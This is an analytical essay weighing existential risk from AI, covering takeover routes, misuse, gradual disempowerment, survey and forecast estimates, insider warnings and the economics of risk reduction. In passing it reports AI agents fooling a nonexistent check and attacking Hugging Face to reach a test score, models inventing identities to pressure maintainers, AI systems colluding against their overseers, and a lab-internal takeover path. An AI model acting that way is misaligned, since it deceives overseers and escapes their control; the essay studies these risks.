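Loss of control could end in catastrophe quickly or slowly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the quick version *decisive* risk, meaning an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence. She calls the slow version *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken political and economic institutions until they can no longer cope.

In 2024, the risk researcher Seth Baum compared the abilities that earlier writers thought an AI takeover would require with those of the language models of the time. He found that the models fell well short, and thought that basic limits of deep learning might keep later models from reaching that level too. But experts disagreed about those limits, and the models had already surprised people, so he did not rule out a takeover by later models. He advised governments to watch for warning signs and to act more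 aggressively if any appeared.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a well-known list of such abilities. By late 2026 the record on them was mixed.

| Ability | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Improving itself | AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still direct it |
| Strategy | Hundreds of agents worked together for days to fool a check that did not exist |
| Manipulating people | Models invented false identities to pressure software maintainers, and the known attempt on a real one failed |
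| Hacking | GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run |
| Developing technology | Models solved some open mathematical problems but did poorly at open-ended research |
| Earning money | Models can do many long software tasks, but still often fail at real ones |

Baum's finding is most clearly out of date on hacking. One of AISI's simulations requires a 32-step attack on a company network. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed almost ten with the same computing budget, and Astra's later success was against a network with stronger defences. Still, breaking into one company's network is much easier than keeping control of thousands while their owners try to take them back.

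His conclusion about strategy and research has held up better. A takeover would require months of good judgement in situations nobody had practised, against human opponents who adapt. No published test comes close to measuring that, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence either way.

An escaped system would also need somewhere to run. Frontier models require many specialised chips, and a data centre's owner is likely to notice unauthorised use of them. The system would need money, and people could cut off its power or network connection. These are serious obstacles, and defenders would have capable AI to help find it.

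A system that stayed inside its developer's company would avoid several of these obstacles because it would already have chips, electricity and legitimate access to the company's code. If the company relied on it to train and test the next model, it could gain influence without breaking into anything, as Apollo Research warns. That makes the laboratory a more worrying place for a takeover to begin than the open internet. Monitoring and limits on access would do the most good there, along with people who can halt a training run and understand the work well enough to know when they should.

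The AI Futures Project points out that using AI for defence fails if the defenders' systems are also misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China deploy AI systems against each other, and the systems make a deal between themselves. That requires unusually bad luck or bad training on both sides, but developers who use similar methods could easily produce similar faults.

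### Misuse by people

Misuse requires much less of the AI. A person supplies the intention and carries out whatever the system can't do, so the system only has to make a dangerous project easier. It does not need to plan for months, hide from its developer or survive on its own.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence, because a request often lacks the context that would show it is dangerous. Writing a persuasive email is harmless in itself, and the request can look the same whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud. They would strengthen the defences an attacker meets later, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which protect people whether or not the attacker used AI.

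The later obstacles to a biological attack include obtaining materials and equipment and having practical laboratory skill. One randomised trial gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Some had help from mid-2025 models, and the rest had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the tasks, against five (6.6%) in the other group, and such small numbers could hide a modest benefit from the models. The result supports the view that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025. It does not show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice, and the trial did not test people who already had training.

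Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, to restricting who can have powerful models. Nuclear non-proliferation works as well as it does because bombs require enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, since the basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of powerful models by a few months, people should use that time to strengthen their defences.

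Their best precedent is software that automatically searches for security holes. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been freely available, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can fix the holes they find. But the transition was difficult, and in the early years of the internet teenagers could take down major websites.

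The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access makes a society better able to respond. It argues that a government needing to tighten sanctions quickly would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The case for resilience is also weaker in biology than in computer security. A company can install a software update overnight, but people have no equivalent protection against a new disease. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps only where suppliers do it.

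In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended, and that the American government has done little about it. Resilience would probably greatly reduce the risk from misuse, but it is still mostly a plan. The extra time that restrictions provide is worth more while the defences are unfinished.

### Gradual loss of influence

AI could also take decisions away from people without attacking anyone or disobeying an instruction. Suppose a bank lets AI handle small loans and, when it does well, larger ones too. After some years, few employees can judge a loan themselves, so nobody can check the system properly. If competitors do the same, a bank that goes back to human judgement loses money. Similar changes in courts, ministries and newsrooms could leave people formally in charge of institutions they no longer understand.

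This route requires only that AI be competent, cheap and widely used. The AI needs no secret goals and perhaps no abilities beyond expert level. Slow diffusion would help by giving people decades to notice the problem and change course, but it doesn't change the direction of the trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, gradual harms such as inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy matter far more than takeover. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they place less weight than Kasirzadeh does on deliberate attackers. They expect people to have a growing role in specifying and supervising AI's work, and expect the risks of uncontrolled systems to discourage people from handing over too much control.

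Their own examples make that check look unreliable. It worked for self-driving cars because a crash is visible and the company responsible is easy to identify. Social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because researchers still can't agree on how much harm recommendation systems do, and regulators were slow to act. A gradual loss of human influence would resemble the social media case more than a car crash, and each step might even be an improvement by the standards of the people taking it.

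Several things could interrupt the process. Laws can reserve some decisions for people, institutions can keep enough trained staff to work without AI, and voters can reject changes they dislike. Unlike in a takeover, no hidden opponent would be trying to prevent a correction. But people have to act while they still have the knowledge and bargaining power to change course, and they may not agree that anything is wrong.

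### Why extinction is harder than disaster or disempowerment

Killing 1% of humanity would mean about 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. Causing extinction would take more than a larger version of the same catastrophe. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive, including people on remote islands, in isolated settlements, and in hiding because they had seen the danger coming. Killing them would take further, deliberate effort, because the disease had failed to reach them.

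RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Its researchers could neither show that AI could cause human extinction by any of these means nor rule it out. They concluded that an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, have access to important physical systems, deceive people or persuade them to help, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. The last condition is especially hard to meet because, as Blake Richards and his co-authors argued, AI depends on human workers for its chips and energy.

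One condition on that list, that the system aims at extinction, may not be necessary. People could die because the system used land, energy or water for something else, as in the paperclip story. But it could do that on a global scale only if people were already unable to stop it, so disempowerment would come before extinction.

Permanently disempowering humanity would be easier than causing its extinction in several ways. A system would not have to find the last survivors or do without human labour. People could go on running the power stations and chip factories, as the subjects of a dictatorship keep its economy going, and many might have little reason to resist if they lived comfortably. A system could also gain control through persuasion, people's dependence on it and legal authority, without a weapon that works everywhere. AI's dependence on human workers is therefore hardly a reason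 to doubt disempowerment, though it is a reason to doubt extinction in the near future.

Keeping control permanently would be harder than seizing it. Human dictators die, their subordinates quarrel, and outsiders intervene. Some of these weaknesses might not apply to an AI system, which would not age and could run many copies of itself. But the copies could still fail or come into conflict, and the people who maintained the machines would have some power to stop them until the machines could maintain themselves.

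## How much fast progress should raise an estimate of the risk

One can write the existential risk from AI by 2050 as a product of two numbers:

risk by 2050 = P(advanced AI arrives by 2050) × conditional risk

Suppose that in 2023 a reader gave advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it did. Her 40% is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 implies if we add a one-in-five chance that such AI doesn't arrive this century. After three years of fast progress, she raises the chance of arrival to 80%. The table compares her with a sceptic who accepts the same news but puts the conditional risk at 0.1%.

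| | Arrival by 2050 | Conditional risk | Risk by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader in 2023 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Reader now, if only arrival changes | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Reader now, if people are also less prepared | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Sceptic in 2023 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Sceptic now | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

No probability can exceed 100%, so shorter timelines alone can multiply either estimate by at most 2.5. That would raise the reader's estimate from 2% to 5% and the sceptic's from 0.04% to 0.1%. The reader's estimate would still be fifty times the sceptic's, because their conditional risks differ by that factor.

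The limit of 2.5 depends on the deadline. If someone raises her estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030 from 2% to 30%, her estimate of the risk by that date rises fifteenfold. With no deadline, someone who always expected advanced AI to come eventually has no reason to change the chance she gives it of ever arriving. So fast progress mostly brings the risk forward, and it adds to the total only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one.

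### Whether an early arrival is more dangerous

A reader who doubles her conditional risk because progress is fast is assuming that advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner. She can make this assumption explicit by estimating the risk separately for each period. For example, she might put the conditional risk at 10% if advanced AI arrives before 2035, when methods of control are still immature, and at 3% if it arrives between 2035 and 2050.

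| | Arrival before 2035 | Arrival 2035 to 2050 | Risk by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 10% | 30% | 1.9% |
| Fast progress | 50% | 30% | 5.9% |

The total chance of arrival doubles but the risk triples, because much more of the probability now falls in the more dangerous period. She hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either period is. If she thought both periods equally dangerous, the risk would only double.

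How much the risk differs between the two periods depends on premise 3. If control requires a fixed amount of research that takes many years, early arrival is much more dangerous. If control is more like computer security, where developers keep repairing faults as they appear, the difference may be small. Later arrival could even be more dangerous, for instance if a slower race gave more countries time to catch up and made an agreement harder. But early arrival would have to halve the conditional risk to cancel a doubling of the arrival figure, and there is little evidence for an effect that large.

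Some of the evidence from 2026 bears directly on the conditional risk, but it concerns how models behave and how well people supervise them. Suppose the reader thinks that an episode like the attack on Hugging Face was twice as likely in a world where control will eventually fail disastrously as in one where it will hold. Her conditional risk of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95. The episode doubles the odds to 10 to 95, which is about 9.5%. The same reasoning raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%. For the episode to raise his estimate to 5%, it would have to be more than 50 times as likely in the dangerous world, and an attack that did limited damage in pursuit of a test score is much weaker evidence than that.

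### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step. He considered the period up to 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks, at a feasible cost | 65% |
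| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises multiply to about 5%. Only the first premise concerns when the technology becomes available. The other five multiply to 7.9%, so his total would have risen only to that figure even if fast progress had made him certain of the first. In 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10%, which he could not have reached through shorter timelines alone.

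Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give too low an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover since the 2000s, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who list the steps to an outcome are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and they forget that later steps are often much more likely once the early ones have happened. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

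Small differences in the probability of each premise have a large effect on the product. Six premises at 60% give 4.7%, and six at 80% give 26%. The same method can also make catastrophe look nearly as likely as not. If humanity has to get six things right to survive and has a 90% chance of each, its chance of survival is only 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Anyone persuaded by Carlsmith's 5% has reason to ask whether they find this 47% equally persuasive.

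Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, which avoids part of the problem, but people can still choose cautious, middling probabilities. His estimate also covers only the risk from AI systems that seek power. People could gradually lose influence to systems that don't, and that would add to the total risk. A list of premises is still useful for showing where two people disagree, even if neither should put much trust in the product of the probabilities.

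### What researchers say when asked

The usual alternative is to ask many people for a single number. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely they thought advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

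The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% have the same median (5%) and the same mean (16.2%). Saying that researchers "put the risk at 5%" is therefore misleading, because many of them put it near zero and others think it is one of the most likely ways for human history to end.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median risk estimate had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Over the same period, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved five years closer.

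The doubling of the median answer is weak evidence that fast progress made researchers think the risk was twice as high. The question has no deadline, so earlier arrival should raise the answer only for people who had doubted that such machines would ever arrive, or who think less preparation makes them more dangerous. People also tend to answer in round numbers, and because 51% of answers were 10% or higher, a slightly different sample could have put the median back near 5%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers are now two years old, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

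Only 10% of the 19,874 people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If the rest had given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, not the respondents' 18%. Nobody knows what they would have said, but at least one researcher stayed out because of his views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

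The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI, and got a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents may find a specific story easier to believe. The effect was small in the 2024 survey, where the mean for all three versions combined was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question.

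The selection of respondents can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used almost the same question to survey people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard. Their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. Some of the gap comes from two more years of progress and from answer options that grouped the probabilities into bands, but most people with no interest in the subject would not have attended.

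Two small polls from autumn 2026 got a lot of attention. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October and did not report a probability of extinction. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Misuse by people was the greatest danger of the next ten years for 37.9%, and misaligned AI was for 20.4%. Even with a random sample of this size, these percentages could be off by eight to ten points.

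The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure. An average would leave out this third group, whose decision not to answer may be the most considered response.

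Asking an AI system does not avoid these problems. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots will get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

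### What months of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical move closer together after hearing each other's arguments. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on those threats and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

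People can easily quote these numbers out of context. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* states that the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was near 3%. That was the experts' estimate, and it was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were all experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussions. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing their estimates by 90% gives risks of roughly 22% and 0.13% if such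 AI arrives, so nearly all of the disagreement was about what would happen afterwards.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty. This suggests that a few more years of capability measurements are unlikely to end the argument.

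The two groups disagreed much less over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. So the sceptics expect serious harm from AI, but they expect people to recover and adapt.

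For the same reason, high probabilities of "catastrophe" don't support a high probability of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, and humanity has recovered from many events of that size.

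Public debate seems to divide along similar lines. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effects on jobs. But the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts, and on existential risk they differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

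Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, agree about what today's systems can do and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how soon more capable systems will come and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, and people's own AI assistants to filter out manipulation by others. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without errors for a century or more.

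Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the language models had to fill in. Still, Koçak and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute used very different methods and found the same kind of disagreement, one that evidence could in principle settle, unlike a clash of values. But the decisive evidence, such as how people cope with the first serious failure of an advanced system, may come too late to be useful.

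### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his own, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from present models low.

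His views are consistent because he is concerned about superintelligence that AI systems might help to build. If he were certain that it would arrive within ten years, his figure would imply an extinction risk of at least 10% given its arrival. If he gave it even odds, the implied risk would be at least 20%. His figure covers only extinction, so it would presumably be higher if it included disempowerment.

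Other insiders have given higher figures that measure different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely could accept Williams's figure and still have a much lower overall estimate. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 method for learning from human preferences, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

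Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt and said that executives who choose careful words in public express fear in private. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that staff who recorded interviews for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, also insisted that they were sincere. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

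The theory that these warnings are advertising doesn't explain some of them well. A salesman might boast that his product is dangerously powerful, but he would be unlikely to add that his company has no plan for controlling it. Coxon had also left the company he was supposedly promoting. Employees who own shares have a reason to play down a risk that might lead governments to restrict their employer. But Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited suspicion because a laboratory pays her, and she was right to do so. Self-interest could lead her to overstate or understate the risk, and outsiders can't tell which.

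Sincere predictions can also be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The engineer was wrong, though one anecdote can't show how reliable such predictions are in general. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and admits that they are not representative and include a disproportionate number of people from safety teams. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take up safety work.

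Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This may be because they know more. But people who joined early often did so because they already expected AI to become powerful and dangerous, and they have since been promoted. Insiders have seen unreleased models, so their estimates deserve more weight on premise 2 than on whether governments and defenders could contain an escaped system, about which they have no special knowledge.

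### How far scepticism remains reasonable

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, considers the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within years. He leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that capabilities are growing fast and doubts only the speed and scale of these predicted changes. One of his reasons is that predictions of sudden, unprecedented change are usually wrong, so they need unusually good evidence.

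Williams knows of no conclusive argument for this scepticism, so he says sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right. He adds that even the best arguments show only that change will be slower and less complete than enthusiasts expect, not that it will go in a different direction.

Even if sceptics are right that progress will be slower, the risk may not be lower. Advanced AI that arrives in 2045 instead of 2030 still arrives before 2050, so the estimated chance of arrival by 2050 stays the same. The delay lowers the risk only if people use the extra 15 years to prepare.

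The forecasting record is also a reason for sceptics to be modest. Williams points out that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. This is good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast models would improve, but weaker evidence about the conditional risk, because someone can be bad at predicting mathematics scores and still be right that people will correct dangerous systems in time.

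Williams's first limit has a large effect on very low estimates. Suppose a sceptic's own reasoning gives a conditional risk of 0.1%, but he allows a 10% chance that the worried are right and that the true figure is 20%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

The sceptic's conditional risk is now about twenty times higher, although he still thinks he is probably right. To keep it below 0.2%, he would have to give the worried side less than about a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Giving weight to the other side changes a worried person's estimate much less, proportionally. Someone who starts at 20% and gives the sceptic an even chance of being right ends up at about 10%.

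People could abuse this reasoning by inventing a terrifying theory and demanding a 10% chance for it. The worried side needs evidence for premises 3 and 4 to justify the probability it asks for. Nobody has shown that an AI system could take over, and the agents of 2026 were only trying to get a passing score. But developers discovered some of their models' worst behaviour only after real attacks, and newer models are getting better at evading the people who monitor them. That record makes it hard to be 99.5% sure that the worried side is wrong. A conditional risk of 1% or 2% is much easier to defend than one of 0.1%. A sceptic who accepts that risk and an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 would put the overall risk at about 1%.

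## How likely a catastrophe must be to count as a serious risk

A sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at about 1% thinks humanity will almost certainly be fine. Premise 5 is that the risk is high enough to demand priority. Whether 1% is enough depends on what giving it priority would involve. People who call this risk serious may mean that someone should study it, or that governments and companies should either pay to reduce it or restrict AI development because of it.

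Studying a risk costs little and is most useful when nobody knows how large the risk is, so a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen is enough to justify it. Paying to reduce the risk requires a rough estimate of its size and some reason to think the money will lower it. Restricting AI harms people who never agreed to it, including patients whom better medicine might have saved, so it requires evidence that the restriction itself would make people safer by enough to justify that harm. Someone can consistently support more research and spending but oppose a pause in AI development.

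### What removing a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. He starts from the value that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

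By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000, but people could spread the cost over a decade or two. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

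The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but a real programme might remove very little of it. To break even, a programme must reduce the risk by its cost divided by $10 million. The table shows this reduction for ten years of spending, ignoring interest.

| Spending per person each year | Cost over ten years | Share of a 1% risk it must remove | Share of a 0.1% risk it must remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
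| $1 | $10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $850 (1% of GDP) | $8,500 | 8.5% | 85% |
| $8,500 (10% of GDP) | $85,000 | 85% | impossible |

A dollar a year per American would pay for about $340 million of research annually, which is easy to justify at either level of risk. Whether larger budgets are justified depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones has to guess. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in his model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he changes one assumption at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also give modest weight to future generations.

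He also ran ten million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, with risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, which is more than the $100,000 that removing the whole risk is worth, and in his model it removes only a third of the risk. He seems to have valued lives in years of income but counted spending in ten-year periods, and his other percentages come from the same equation. If his guess about effectiveness is right, spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

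There is still a case for spending to reduce the risk, but it depends much more on how effective the spending is than Jones's results suggest. Spending 1% of GDP against a 1% risk is worthwhile if it removes about a twelfth of the risk. The first few billion dollars might be more effective than that because they would fund the most obvious work, but nobody has measured their effect. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

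Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model, in which AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. It finds that even at a risk of about 1%, the estimate it attributes to Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. The model assumes that this payment eliminates the risk, so the result is the value of complete safety, not a budget for measures that might fail.

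Jones's main case counts only people alive today. Some advocates of reducing existential risk rely instead on the vast number of people who might live in the future, a view called *longtermism*. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

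The value of a life measures only how bad it is to die, and permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. If a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and extinction makes up only a tenth of that, her risk of death is 0.1%. She would then have to justify large spending mainly by the value she places on human control.

### When a probability is too small

In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he is honest, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Critics suspect that arguments about extinction work the same way, since anyone can invent a danger, give it a tiny probability and multiply it by the number of people who might ever live.

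*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the planet, contains figures that show how much it can be worth to remove even a tiny risk of extinction. At $5 million a life, the deaths of six billion people come to $30 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of those deaths is worth $30 million. The article also discusses counting future lives, at $129,000 per year of life. If humanity would otherwise last another billion years, removing the same risk is worth about $774 trillion, more than the world produces in several years.

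Counting only people now alive therefore limits how much spending a tiny probability can justify. Jones finds that if the risk is 0.1%, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero. That risk is still vastly more likely than the mugger's story in Pascal's mugging, so the cost-benefit case for large budgets fails well before probabilities get that small.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe AI could help prevent other catastrophes. Someone could therefore invent a one-in-a-billion chance that delaying AI dooms humanity as easily as a tiny chance that building it does, and nobody could tell which was larger. A probability of 1% or 10% is different because evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people supervise them can raise or lower it.

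### Estimating something that has never happened

The risk from AI has no base rate like the one insurers get by counting house fires, because humanity has never gone extinct and no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control. *ARCHES* cites research showing that people struggle to estimate the probabilities of rare or unprecedented events, and treats this as a reason to fear that society will not prepare for extinction. This difficulty is an equally good reason to distrust high estimates of the risk.

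The lack of a base rate for an AI catastrophe doesn't make its probability zero. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do extensive harm. They want governments to use models, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. The nuclear example somewhat overstates the case for concern, because physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory for advanced AI.

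Past false alarms do not provide the missing base rate either. In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini went to a dinner hosted by OpenAI to argue that the company's caution about GPT-2 was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says he was right for the wrong reasons. He says the model was harmless only because it was so incompetent, and that people had reason to worry about its successors.

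Researchers can still measure some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. They can track how often agents exceed their instructions, how often monitors miss it and how long a repair takes. These figures don't give a probability of extinction, but they show whether the situation is getting better or worse. The lack of a base rate is therefore a good reason to pay for more evidence and a reason for caution about measures that are very expensive or hard to reverse.

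### Attention and present harms

In July 2025, Brookings argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI. It cited a remark, attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, comparing worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars. It argued that there was plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research by late 2026, so that reason no longer holds.

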